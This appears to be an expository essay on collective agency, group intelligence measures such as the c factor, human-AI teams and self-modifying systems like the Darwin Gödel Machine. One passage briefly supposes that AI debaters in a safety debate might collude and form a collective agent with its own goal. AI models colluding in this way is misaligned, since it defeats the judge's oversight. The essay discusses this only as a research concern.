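If a northern and a southern country both have $A/B=10$ and $D/B=0.5$, total emissions are 10/2 = 5 and each country emits 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If a campaign in the north then lowers $A/B$ there to 8, the total falls to 9/2 = 4.5, the north emits 4 − 2.25 = 1.75 and the south emits 5 − 2.25 = 2.75. The south pollutes more although nobody there has changed their mind, because an extra unit does less harm when the total is lower.

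If real voters produced these numbers, each country would be behaving like one person with stable preferences, however much its citizens disagreed. The southern figure would be the better evidence because we had to use the value of $A/B$ from before the campaign, while for the north we could pick a value afterwards to match whatever happened.

A single observation of the south's emissions can't determine both $A/B$ and $D/B$. The original 2.5 would also fit if both countries had $A/B=15$ and $D/B=1$. We can tell these cases apart by changing only the north and watching the south. When the total falls by 0.5, the south's emissions rise by 0.25 if its $D/B$ is 0.5, but by 0.5 if its $D/B$ is 1. Once we know the south's $D/B$, we can test the model on a bigger campaign. If $A/B$ in the north falls to 6, the total should be 4, with 1 from the north and 3 from the south. If southern voters then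 settle on 3, the model will have correctly predicted a figure that wasn't used to fit it.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation with five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each citizen had a utility function of the same form as a country's, but with different parameter values. The researchers then lowered the citizens' preference for pollution by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to convert each one into a value of $A/B$ for each country, and tested it on 500 new ones. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels that occur when nobody's preferences change.

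| How each country decides | Error with countries as agents | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| A random citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

In Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments make honest reporting the best strategy for each of them. The country then picks the pollution level with the highest total utility. The sum of utility functions of this form has the same form, so a VCG country is exactly the kind of agent the model assumes. The 95.0% is therefore more a check on the fitting method than a discovery, and the remaining error comes from the fitting.

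Median voting, which picks the middle vote, has no such guarantee, so its 88.6% is more interesting. Part of the explanation is probably that the middle of a hundred or more votes moves gradually as preferences change, whoever the voters are.

When a random citizen decides, the result depends mostly on who that is. The simulated citizens of one country can differ by a factor of more than three in $A/B$, while the taxes and campaigns lower any citizen's appetite for pollution by less than a third. The random choice of citizen therefore hides most of the effect of the taxes and campaigns, which the network is trying to learn. Such a country can still act like an agent for a while. Once we know which citizen is in charge, we can predict the country from that citizen's preferences until the next draw, but the country has no goal that lasts from one decision to the next.

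The result for median voting is weaker evidence than it looks. Once $D/B$ is known, rearranging the formula for $q_c$ gives

$$\frac{A_c}{B_c}=2\left(q_c+\frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q\right),$$

so there is a set of $A/B$ values to fit any five pollution levels. The network also used the preference changes of all 1,000 citizens to estimate each country's $A/B$. It could therefore have done well whenever pollution was predictable from citizens' preferences, whether or not the countries behaved like agents. A network that predicted pollution directly, with no agents in the model, might have done just as well, but the only comparison was with the baseline. A stricter test would let each country's $A/B$ depend only on its own citizens. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept in which they put simplicity before realism.

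### Parts that can't add up to an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, roughly speaking, a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts ever changes its policy. A part with a fixed policy can still react to events. A vending machine gives out a different drink for each button, but it would keep following that rule even if the drinks turned out to be poisonous.

The theorem has three conditions:

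- Every part behind the group's decision keeps the same policy whatever the circumstances.
- The simple model keeps all the information on which those parts act.
- Every situation in the simple model matches one that someone could bring about in the detailed model.

The second condition prevents us from mistaking a change in circumstances for a change in policy. Suppose a shop assistant always puts umbrellas in the window when it rains, but our simple model records only the month. In an unusually wet June, the shop will seem to have adopted a new policy, although the assistant's rule hasn't changed.

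If termites follow fixed building rules, the theorem suggests that their colony isn't a non-trivial agent, even though "it is trying to build a mound" predicts much of what it does. Including evolution in the system might change the answer, just as including the designers does for the thermostat.

Fish schools raise the same problem. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (Heins, 2026) studies a simulation of golden shiners, small fish that prefer dim water but can't individually tell which direction is darker. The simulated fish follow their neighbours and swim faster in brighter water, which is enough for the school to find shade. Heins showed that the differences in speed contain evidence about the direction of the shade, and built a model in which the school estimates that direction. In schools of 64, the estimate's agreement with the true direction at the centre of the school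 was 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Shuffling the speeds among nearby fish reduced the agreement to almost zero.

The model is worse for large schools. With 256 fish the agreement fell to 0.54, partly because the true direction varies across a school of that size. The model was also overconfident for schools of 32 or more, and at 128 fish its squared errors were about three times as large as its uncertainty estimates implied. Heins hypothesises that the school's movements carry out this estimation. Even if they do, the fish would still slow down in dark water after it became dangerous. The school may therefore have something like a belief about where the shade is without being a non-trivial agent.

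Jørgensen and colleagues hope that such theorems could help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method could fail if the debaters colluded, which would make them a collective agent with a goal of its own. The theorem may not cover language models, though. A model whose weights no longer change has a fixed policy in one sense, but a prompt describing new circumstances can change almost everything it does.

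### Different groups, same behaviour

A model that treats a group as one agent can fit the group's behavior well without showing what happens inside it. Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025), in *As One and Many*, simulated groups of 4 to 100 members who voted on which of three slot machines to play. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other two 20%. They then fitted a model of a single player to each group's choices and estimated how decisive this player was, meaning how reliably it picked the option it considered best.

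If the members were identical and each machine's chance of being the group's choice matched its share of the votes, the group was exactly as decisive as its members. Majority rule made the group far more decisive, especially when it was large, because the members' random mistakes mostly cancelled out. When the members wanted different outcomes, the group seemed indecisive. Someone who saw only its choices couldn't tell whether all the members hesitated or determined factions kept outvoting each other. Waade and colleagues, who tried only one kind of model, acknowledge that different models can produce the same behaviour and that the researcher has to choose which to try.

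Real groups can also be more consistent than their members. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* cites experiments in which adding an inferior option, or decoy, changed which of the other options individual ants preferred but did not affect whole colonies. This is possibly because many ants in a colony know only one of the available nests, so they have nothing to compare it with. A model with stable preferences may therefore fit the colony better than it fits any single ant. However, *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that ant colonies resist such effects only in some situations, and that a slime mould changes its preferences among foods when more options are available.

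The framework also describes groups only after they have settled into an equilibrium. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that AI agents which learn from each other can instead cycle through strategies, as each agent's change prompts another to change.

Some philosophers object to judging groups by their outward behaviour at all. *Explaining collective agency* argues against treating an organised group as a black box, and gives a role to what its members believe and intend. Even someone who only wants good predictions has a reason to agree. Suppose a board has voted 6 to 5 for expansion every year for a decade. "The company wants to grow" has predicted every vote correctly, but only someone who knows how the directors voted will expect a change when one of the six retires.

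## Measuring how capable the collective is

If a quiz team gets 14 questions out of 20 right, and its four members would have got 8, 9, 11 and 16 right alone, the team did better than its members' average of 11 but worse than its best member. A stricter comparison gives the best member the same resources as the whole team. Four people spend a total of four hours on a one-hour quiz, so we would ask how the best member would do alone with four hours. People who say that a group is smarter than its members often don't specify which comparison they mean, and the average member is the easiest to beat.

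Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, compared 105 pairs of students with the average of the two members working alone. The pairs did better on all five tests. On a test of questions with tempting wrong answers, the average rose from 48% to 70%. (One question gives the price of a bat and a ball as $1.10 together, with the bat costing $1 more, and asks for the price of the ball. Many people say 10 cents, but the answer is 5.)

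These results don't show that pairs beat their better member. If one student would score 26% alone and the other 70%, their average is also 48%, so the pair could reach 70% by copying the better one. The students had already answered the same questions alone, and some might have improved on a second try without a partner. The second try can't be the whole explanation, because pairs also did better on two tests that gave them new questions. On one of these, the students had to memorise which symptoms went with which form of a virus, and accuracy rose from 55% to 86%, probably because two people remember more than one.

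### Averaging and voting

When a group's answer is just the average of its members' guesses, we can calculate exactly how much it gains over the average member. Suppose the true value is 10 and three people guess 8, 10 and 15. The mean is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The members' own squared errors are 4, 0 and 25, which average 9.67. The squared distances between their guesses and the crowd's mean are 9, 1 and 16, which average 8.67. The crowd's error is the difference, 9.67 − 8.67 = 1. The same relation holds for any set of guesses:

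$$(\bar{x}-\theta)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\theta)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(x_i-\bar{x})^2,$$

where $\theta$ is the true value, $x_i$ is the guess of member $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the $n$ guesses.

The last term is the spread of the guesses. It can't be negative, so by this measure no crowd can do worse than its average member. Almost every crowd beats its average member, so that result doesn't distinguish this crowd from others. A crowd can still do worse than its best member, as this one does against the person who guessed 10. In the invented example of five visitors guessing the weight of a 540 kg ox, the average beat the best guess, with an error of 1 kg against 5 kg, but other guesses could easily have given the opposite result. Still, nobody at a fair can know beforehand who will guess best, which is a good practical reason to take the average.

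A new member can help even with a bad guess. If a fourth person guesses 6, the mean becomes 9.75 and the squared error falls from 1 to 0.06, because the low guess offsets the crowd's overestimate. A guess of 14 is just as far from the truth, but it adds to the overestimate and raises the squared error to 3.06. A wider spread of guesses can also make the mean less accurate. A fourth guess of 30 raises the spread from 8.67 to about 74 and moves the mean to 15.75.

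Groups can vote when a question has a fixed list of answers. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) describes a study in which Kosinski and colleagues gave people an online version of Raven's matrices, a test of abstract pattern puzzles. They then randomly combined people's answers into groups of 2 to 20 and took each group's most common answer to each puzzle. Individuals had an average IQ of 122, and groups of 12 scored the equivalent of 145. Each puzzle has eight options, so if four members of a group of 12 know the answer and the other eight guess at random, the right answer gets about five votes and each wrong one gets about one.

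The members of these groups never spoke to each other, so the groups are a useful baseline. If 12 similar people discuss the puzzles and score 140, the discussion probably lowered their score. Voting works less well on questions like the one about the bat and the ball, because most people who get them wrong give the same wrong answer. One person who can explain why the ball costs 5 cents may help the group more than ten extra votes.

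### One score for many tasks

Psychologists use a method from intelligence testing to find out whether groups have a general ability or are just good at some tasks, such as puzzles, and bad at others, such as planning. They give many groups the same set of tasks, calculate how the scores on each pair of tasks correlate across the groups, and extract a common factor. In the simplest version, this factor is the weighted sum of the task scores that accounts for as much of the variation between groups as possible. If groups that do well on one task tend to do well on the others, the factor accounts for much of the variation, and a group's score on it is called its collective intelligence, or $c$. Engel and Malone used a score of this kind when they tested whether phi correlated with group performance.

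Researchers often report the share of the variance that the first factor accounts for. If $k$ tasks all correlate with each other at $r$, this share is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}.$$

If five tasks all correlate with one another at 0.3, the first principal component accounts for (1 + 4 × 0.3)/5 = 44% of the variance. With three such tasks it accounts for 53%, although they are no more closely related than the five.

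| Correlation between tasks | 3 tasks | 5 tasks | 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 28% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 44% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 60% | 55% |

The percentage alone is therefore weak evidence for $c$. Three completely unrelated tasks give a first factor with 33% of the variance, which is within the 30 to 50% that advocates of $c$ have looked for, the range found in individual intelligence tests. Rowe and colleagues list a study by Barlow and Dennis in which the first factor reached 42% even though only half of the correlations between tasks were positive, and Barlow and Dennis did not conclude that they had found collective intelligence.

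The percentage also overstates how much the factor matters for each task. With five tasks that correlate at 0.3, the factor's share is 44%, but the shared ability accounts for only 30% of the variation on any one task. The other 14 percentage points come from variation specific to single tasks, which this calculation includes in the factor.

### The original experiments

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues ran two studies with 699 people for *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). In the first, 40 groups of three worked together for up to five hours. They thought up ideas, solved pattern puzzles, made moral judgments, planned a shopping trip and typed a text, then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

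In the first study, the five tasks had an average correlation of 0.28, and the first factor accounted for 43% of the variance. The formula gives 42% for five tasks with that average correlation, so the 43% adds almost no information beyond the correlations themselves. In the second study, the first factor accounted for 44%. A method that leaves out variation specific to single tasks gave lower shares of 31% and 35%.

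Stronger evidence comes from the final tasks, which were not part of the score. In the first study, $c$ had a correlation of 0.52 with performance at checkers, while the members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Both figures are imprecise because there were only 40 groups, and the true correlation for $c$ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.7. The typing task, which tested how well three people could copy a text together, had a correlation of 0.44 with checkers, so this one test provided most of the predictive power.

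Woolley and colleagues also gave the design task to 63 people working alone. Their intelligence predicted how well they did (a correlation of 0.33), but the average intelligence of a group did not significantly predict how well the group did (0.18). The difference between these correlations could easily arise by chance in samples of this size, so it is not good evidence that intelligence matters less in groups.

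Across both studies, $c$ had a correlation of just 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict it. Three other things did:

- Groups had higher scores if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26).
- Groups had lower scores if a few people did most of the talking (−0.41 between $c$ and the variance in speaking turns, in the groups that wore recording badges).
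- Groups with a higher proportion of women had higher scores (0.23), largely because women did better on the emotion test.

When the researchers put all three into one model, only the emotion test remained significant, and only just (p = 0.05). The study doesn't show that any of the three is a cause, because nobody made some groups share the talking and left others alone. A group that is making no progress may let one member take over, so poor performance could lead to unequal talking.

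### Support from pooled data

*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) pooled 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It found strong support for a general factor, $c$, which also predicted performance on tasks outside the test. How the members worked together predicted $c$ best, followed by their individual skill and then the composition of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021) reports that how members worked together was about twice as important as individual skill. The data included strangers and people who already worked together, both online and face to face, so the result doesn't depend on one kind of laboratory group.

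*The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) analysed data from the same number of people and groups and concluded that collective intelligence has three parts: memory, attention and reasoning. This model fitted better than the alternatives, especially for established groups. The model is hierarchical, so it doesn't contradict the earlier finding of a general factor, but two groups with the same $c$ may be good at different things. Someone choosing a team to monitor a power station would presumably care more about the team's attention than its overall score.

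### What the critics found

Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six published samples and concluded that the evidence for $c$ was weak. The factor explained little of the variation on many of the tasks. In the first of the original studies, for example, $c$ explained about 14% of the variation in brainstorming (a correlation of 0.38), even though brainstorming was itself part of the $c$ score.

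They also argued that groups which make little effort could produce a false factor. Suppose that five tasks have nothing in common, but one group in ten doesn't try and scores two standard deviations below the rest on all of them. Scores on the tasks will then correlate at about 0.26, close to the 0.28 in the original study. Their other concern was that the same people do every task, so what looks like an ability of the group could be the abilities of its members.

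In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that the data don't support either explanation, and that Crede and Howardson had misinterpreted the correlations with individual tasks. Rowe and colleagues also defend $c$, by comparing it with the general factor for individuals. Across eight samples, $c$ accounted for about 30% of the variation on an average task, which is below a common threshold of 50%. But when 85 people took an ordinary intelligence test, the general factor also accounted for 30%. Rejecting $c$ for falling below the threshold would therefore mean rejecting a good deal of intelligence testing as well.

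The dispute about members' intelligence is harder to settle. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reports three studies with 312 people and attributes about 80% of the differences in group performance to individual IQ. The original studies found a correlation of 0.15, which corresponds to about 2%. Small samples can't explain all of this gap, but the choice of tasks might. Bates and Gupta included tasks known to measure individual intelligence well, such as Raven's matrices and filling in missing letters. Typing a text together or planning a shopping trip probably depends more on coordination. If so, $c$ partly reflects which tasks the researcher picked.

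Rowe and colleagues searched for every study of the factor up to November 2019. In eight samples with 857 groups, $c$ had an average correlation of 0.26 with performance on a separate task (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.40). The members' average IQ had a correlation of only 0.06 in the five samples that measured it. This does not clearly show that $c$ is the better predictor, because earlier reviews of other group research had put the correlation between average IQ and group performance at 0.28. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect correlations of this size reliably.

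The most worrying finding is that every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. The independent studies were small, with 26 to 86 groups, and often used different tasks, so their failures don't show that the original results were wrong. Rowe and colleagues don't regard the case against $c$ as established, but they advise organisations not to rely on $c$ yet.

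The predictors of collective intelligence have less support than the general factor itself. *High-performing teams* reports no significant relationship between collective intelligence and turn-taking, the emotion test or the percentage of women, though conscientious members did seem to help. Blanchard and colleagues note that the emotion test also measures vocabulary, and they used a different emotion test in their own study of pairs. Their title gives the recipe as equal parts cognitive ability and confidence "plus a pinch of social sensitivity". They calculated collective intelligence from three tasks after removing a geography quiz whose scores were almost unrelated to scores on the others. Removing it was defensible because the quiz was not very reliable, but leaving out tasks that don't fit also makes a general factor easier to find.

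Blanchard and colleagues also cite Graf-Drasch and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies, which found a single factor only for well-structured tasks, those with a clear route to one correct answer. That would limit the factor's use for a parliament or a design studio. A manager can still use the method by testing teams on several tasks that resemble their real work and checking whether the scores predict results outside the test. Without also testing each member alone, the manager can't know whether the team added anything.

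### When a person and a program work together

The same comparisons apply when some members are computer programs. Suppose a radiologist reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and a program reads 90. Both are right about 74, only the program is right about 16, only the radiologist is right about 6, and both are wrong about 4. If they settle every disagreement by tossing a coin, they can expect to get 74 + 8 + 3 = 85 right. This is better than the radiologist alone and equal to the average of the two, but the hospital would do better to use only the program.

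The team beats the program only if the radiologist corrects its mistakes more often than they wrongly overrule it. A radiologist who corrects all six possible mistakes can wrongly overrule the program at most five times if the team is to do better. Adding a person helps if they can tell when the program is wrong, and someone who reads scans less well overall may be better at this than a colleague with a higher score.

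A study can also make a mixed team look good by counting only some of the cases. In the experiment that Riedl and Rosas discuss, people using an AI system improved on questions that the AI could not answer alone. These questions are like the scans that the program gets wrong. To judge whether the team is better than the AI overall, we also need to know how often people rejected the AI's correct answers.

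### Many AI agents against one

The comparison at equal resources is easier with AI agents, because a researcher can count the computing each side uses. Suppose 1,000 steps are available, either to one agent or split equally among ten. If each of the ten uses 5 steps to communicate with each of the other nine, it has 55 of its 100 steps left, so the team has 550 steps for the task itself. With 15 agents, each would have about 67 steps but would need 70 just to communicate.

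A team loses much less if the task divides into independent parts. Ten agents that each read 100 separate contracts hardly need to communicate. They will finish sooner than one agent that reads all 1,000, but their answers may be no better.

If the agents are copies of one model, they may also make the same mistakes. Suppose they estimate a quantity without leaning consistently too high or too low, each with an average squared error of $\sigma^2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. The mean of $n$ estimates then has an average squared error of

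$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

With $\sigma^2 = 100$ and $\rho = 0.6$, ten agents reduce the squared error to 64, but a thousand agents only reduce it to just over 60. Ten agents with uncorrelated errors would reduce it to 10. If one agent could use ten times the computing to reduce its squared error to 50, it would be more accurate than any number of correlated copies. Replacing some of the copies with a different model may help more than adding more copies, even if the other model is slightly worse.

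If a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on software, one agent can keep trying until it succeeds. If each attempt succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. A team that uses as much computing as ten attempts and succeeds 90% of the time does much better than a single attempt, but worse than one agent with the same resources.

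Riedl gave ten language models a guessing game in which each chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden total. The agents couldn't communicate. A single agent choosing all ten numbers could find any total from 0 to 500 within nine rounds by halving the remaining range each time. The game is therefore a good test of how agents coordinate, but success at it doesn't show that ten agents can do more than one agent can.

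Extending the collective intelligence factor to AI teams raises another problem, because the factor describes differences between groups. Two hundred teams with the same model and prompts would differ mainly by luck, so their scores on different tasks might hardly correlate, and there would then be no general factor even if every team were excellent. To find a general factor, the researcher would need teams that differ in their models, instructions or organisation, and the result would depend on which teams were included. A few teams built on a very weak model would do badly at everything and produce a large first factor, just as the groups that don't try would.

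### Measuring members and groups together

A group can perform well without benefiting its members. In *Socially-Minded Intelligence*, Bingley, Haslam and Wiles (2024) give the example of a researcher who wants to be the first author of widely cited papers. This researcher may do better in a fragmented laboratory, where they can claim first authorship more often, than in a close-knit one that shares authorship evenly. Neither a test of collective intelligence nor an IQ test would measure how well the laboratory serves the researcher's goal.

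They propose measuring how well people or machines can switch between acting as individuals and acting as group members, depending on the situation and the goal. For a person $p$, the score is

$$\mathrm{ISMI}_p=\mathrm{SMA}_p\sum_{q}\mathrm{SSI}_{pq}\,\mathrm{GA}_{pq}.$$

$\mathrm{SMA}$ is the person's ability to work with others, from 0 to 1. $\mathrm{SSI}$ is how far the person and another person $q$ see themselves as part of the same group, also from 0 to 1. $\mathrm{GA}$ is how well their goals match, from −1 for opposed to 1 for identical. If a person with an ability of 0.7 has one colleague, and $\mathrm{SSI}$ and $\mathrm{GA}$ are both 0.5, the person's score is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.18. A colleague with opposed goals can make the score negative.

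A group's score is an average over its $N$ members:

$$\mathrm{GSMI}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m}\mathrm{SMA}_m\,\mathrm{GI}_m\,\mathrm{SIGA}_m.$$

Here $\mathrm{GI}$ is how strongly a member identifies with the group. $\mathrm{SIGA}$ is how well the group's goals match those of the identity that matters most to the member at the time, such as "nurse", "union member" or "parent". In one of their examples, two members score 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.11 and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.19, so the group scores 0.15.

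Bingley and colleagues derived these formulas from properties they thought such a measure should have, and the formulas have some odd consequences. Because a person's score is a sum, a hundred acquaintances who score 0.1 on both scales count as much as one partner who scores 1 on both. The group formula also gives a low score to a member who doesn't identify with the group but works effectively for its goals, although Bingley and colleagues say groups benefit from people who act independently.

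The group score doesn't measure competence either, as Bingley and colleagues acknowledge. For example, ten devoted amateurs could get a perfect score and still be unable to fix a boiler. Socially minded intelligence is therefore best treated as a possible addition to tests of performance. Bingley and colleagues suggest that, for an AI agent, identifying with a group could mean giving more weight to information from fellow members, to their influence on its decisions and to actions that benefit them. A researcher could measure each of these by changing what the other members say or need and watching how the agent responds.

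### Systems too large for a set of tasks

None of these methods can yet produce a general score for the internet together with its users. Studies of the collective intelligence factor have typically used groups of two to six people, all of whom could work on the same task. No comparable set of tasks exists for a system with billions of members. If someone posts a puzzle online and gets a correct answer within a minute, the answer came only from the few people and programs that happened to work on it.

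There is also only one internet, and a common factor comes from differences between many groups, so testing the internet on more tasks would not produce one. Comparing it with a single member at equal resources fails too, because no member could use all of the world's computers and working hours.

An observer can still measure the parts that exist in large numbers. Engel and Malone did this when they compared the editors of 999 Wikipedia articles, and others could do the same with open-source projects or online forums. An observer can also score a very large system on a single task with a clear result, such as how quickly an online encyclopedia removes false statements, and repeat the measurement every year to look for improvement. But one such score is no evidence of general ability, because an encyclopedia may remove falsehoods within minutes while its editors take years to notice that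 an important article is missing.

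## Deciding whether the system modifies itself

A library can change in at least four ways, which illustrate four steps on a scale. Readers borrow 200 books in a morning, so the shelves are emptier at noon. Over the year, the librarians notice that cookbooks are always out on loan and get into the habit of buying more of them. The director raises the loan limit from five books to ten. Later, the director gives up the power to set such limits and lets the readers vote on them.

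| Step | What changes | Question to ask | In the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State | Is something different, although the system would still respond to the same situation in the same way? | Books are out on loan |
| 2 | Habits | Does the system respond differently because of its experience, although its rules are the same? | Librarians buy more cookbooks |
| 3 | Rules | Has a new rule replaced an old one? | The loan limit rises to ten |
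| 4 | Rules for changing rules | Has the procedure for replacing rules changed? | Readers vote on loan limits |

A simple thermostat reaches only the first step, which isn't self-modification. A website that strengthens the links its readers use reaches the second, because clicks change the links but not the rule for updating them. This is a weak form of self-modification, since anything that learns does it. People who say that a company or a network "rewrites itself" usually mean the third or fourth step.

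The cause of the change must also lie inside the system's boundary. If consultants write the library's new loan rules, the library hasn't modified itself unless we count the consultants as staff. With a wide enough boundary, everything modifies itself, even a thermostat if we include the factory that updates its software.

An outside event can prompt a change without determining what the change is. If a city cuts its library's budget and the staff choose to close on Mondays, the change comes from inside the library, because the staff could have bought fewer books instead. It would come from outside if the city had ordered the library to close on Mondays.

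### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

The purest case of self-modification is a theoretical design named after the logician Kurt Gödel. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with a problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, whatever is known about the surroundings, and a utility function. This is typically the total reward that the machine can expect in the rest of its life:

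$$u(s,Env)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right],$$

where $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of its surroundings, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ is the present and $T$ is the end of the machine's life. The machine then works as follows:

1. The searcher generates a possible rewrite and tries to prove something about it.
2. It checks whether it has proved that making the rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
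3. If it has, the machine makes the rewrite immediately, even if this replaces the searcher itself. Otherwise the search goes on.

While the machine keeps its present program, it continues to search for rewrites, so it doesn't automatically take the first improvement it finds. Suppose the present program would bring an expected reward of 50 if it never changed, and one rewrite would bring 60. If the machine also has an even chance of soon finding a rewrite worth 80, and could otherwise fall back on the first one, waiting is worth about 70. The machine can't prove that it should switch now, so it waits. Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes is the best choice in this sense, provided that its axioms are consistent.

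The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a real machine would also run out of time and memory. In theory, though, it clearly reaches the fourth step, because its procedure for change is the proof searcher, which it can replace.

### Testing instead of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that in practice most changes cannot be proved beneficial. For example, a new testing tool might help a programming agent or confuse it, depending on the language model that runs the agent. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) therefore tries out each change.

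The DGM starts with one agent, made up of a language model, code that guides the model's work, and two tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the DGM picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent analyses records of its own attempts at programming tasks, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The DGM then tests the new agent on 10 tasks, and on more if it does well. The new agent enters the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

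After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves tools that could edit a few lines instead of a whole file. They had also started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. Keeping weaker agents helped, because two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their parents.

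In the DGM, the system that modifies itself is the archive rather than any single agent, because each parent stays in the archive unchanged and its modified copy is added. The archive reaches the third step because the agents' working methods change. It also reaches part of the fourth, since the code that an agent rewrites includes the tools it uses to rewrite code. To test whether this matters, Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications. The new agents improved at first, but progress soon tapered off.

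The rest of the fourth step is missing, because the agents can't change how the DGM picks parents or maintains the archive. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, is also fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) similarly counts the agents' code and the archive as the part that changes and the model as an outside resource. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent's score rose to 59.5%. The DGM didn't make this change, unless we count the researchers as part of the system. The first agent scored only 19.0% with the newer model, so the rewritten code still made a large difference.

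Other systems make different parts changeable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) bases each change on a comparison of several agents' attempts at the same task, whereas earlier systems usually looked at one agent's failure. Dream-RSI does roughly the opposite of the DGM, improving the exploration strategy and leaving the programming agent unchanged. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can edit the modification procedure itself, so they fit the fourth step more fully.

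Scores have risen too. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists results of 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. The systems that achieved these results used different language models, so we can't tell from the scores which system is best at modifying itself.

### Engelbart's three levels of activity

Organisations have worked on their own methods for much longer than programs have. *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* explains the three kinds of work that Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, distinguished in an organisation. The A activity is the organisation's main work, such as building mousetraps. The B activity is any effort to improve how it does A, and the C activity is any effort to improve how it does B.

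A mousetrap factory that rearranges its assembly line so that fewer springs break is engaged in B activity. If the managers then notice that workers' suggestions take six months to reach anyone who can act on them, and let each team try its own ideas for a week, they are engaged in C activity. *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* recommends that every organisation make B activity permanent and make improving its ability to improve part of its strategy.

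B and C activities often lead to the third and fourth steps of the scale, but those labels describe what people are working on, not what has changed. A quality department can spend a year on a report that nobody reads, so no procedure changes. C activity can also succeed without changing any rules, for example if the factory buys its quality department a faster testing machine. To place an organisation on the scale, an observer needs to see its old and new procedures, not just a department called "continuous improvement".

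The levels also depend on where we draw the system's boundary. Engelbart (2003) held in *Improving Our Ability to Improve* that solutions come from people augmented by computers, not from computers alone. If we included only the factory's machines in the system, almost all of the factory's B and C activity would count as redesign from outside. In the DGM, by contrast, the same code does both A and B, because solving programming tasks and rewriting an agent both consist of editing code.

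### How Wikipedia changes its rules

Wikipedia's editors write its rules as well as its articles. Under Wikipedia's policy on policies and guidelines, an editor who wants a new policy drafts it, revises it after feedback and opens a discussion that usually lasts a week to a couple of months. An experienced editor who wasn't involved then judges whether there is a consensus, without simply counting votes. Editors can demote outdated policies in a similar way, and they may edit a policy page without asking anyone first.

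They used this power in March 2026, when editors of the English edition banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite articles, with a few exceptions. Adair (2026) reports in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that the previous rule banned only generating new articles from scratch, and that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. Outsiders had created much of the pressure by submitting AI-generated text, but the editors chose how to respond. Editors of the German edition faced similar pressure but held a formal vote, which went 208 to 108 for a ban that also covers discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*.

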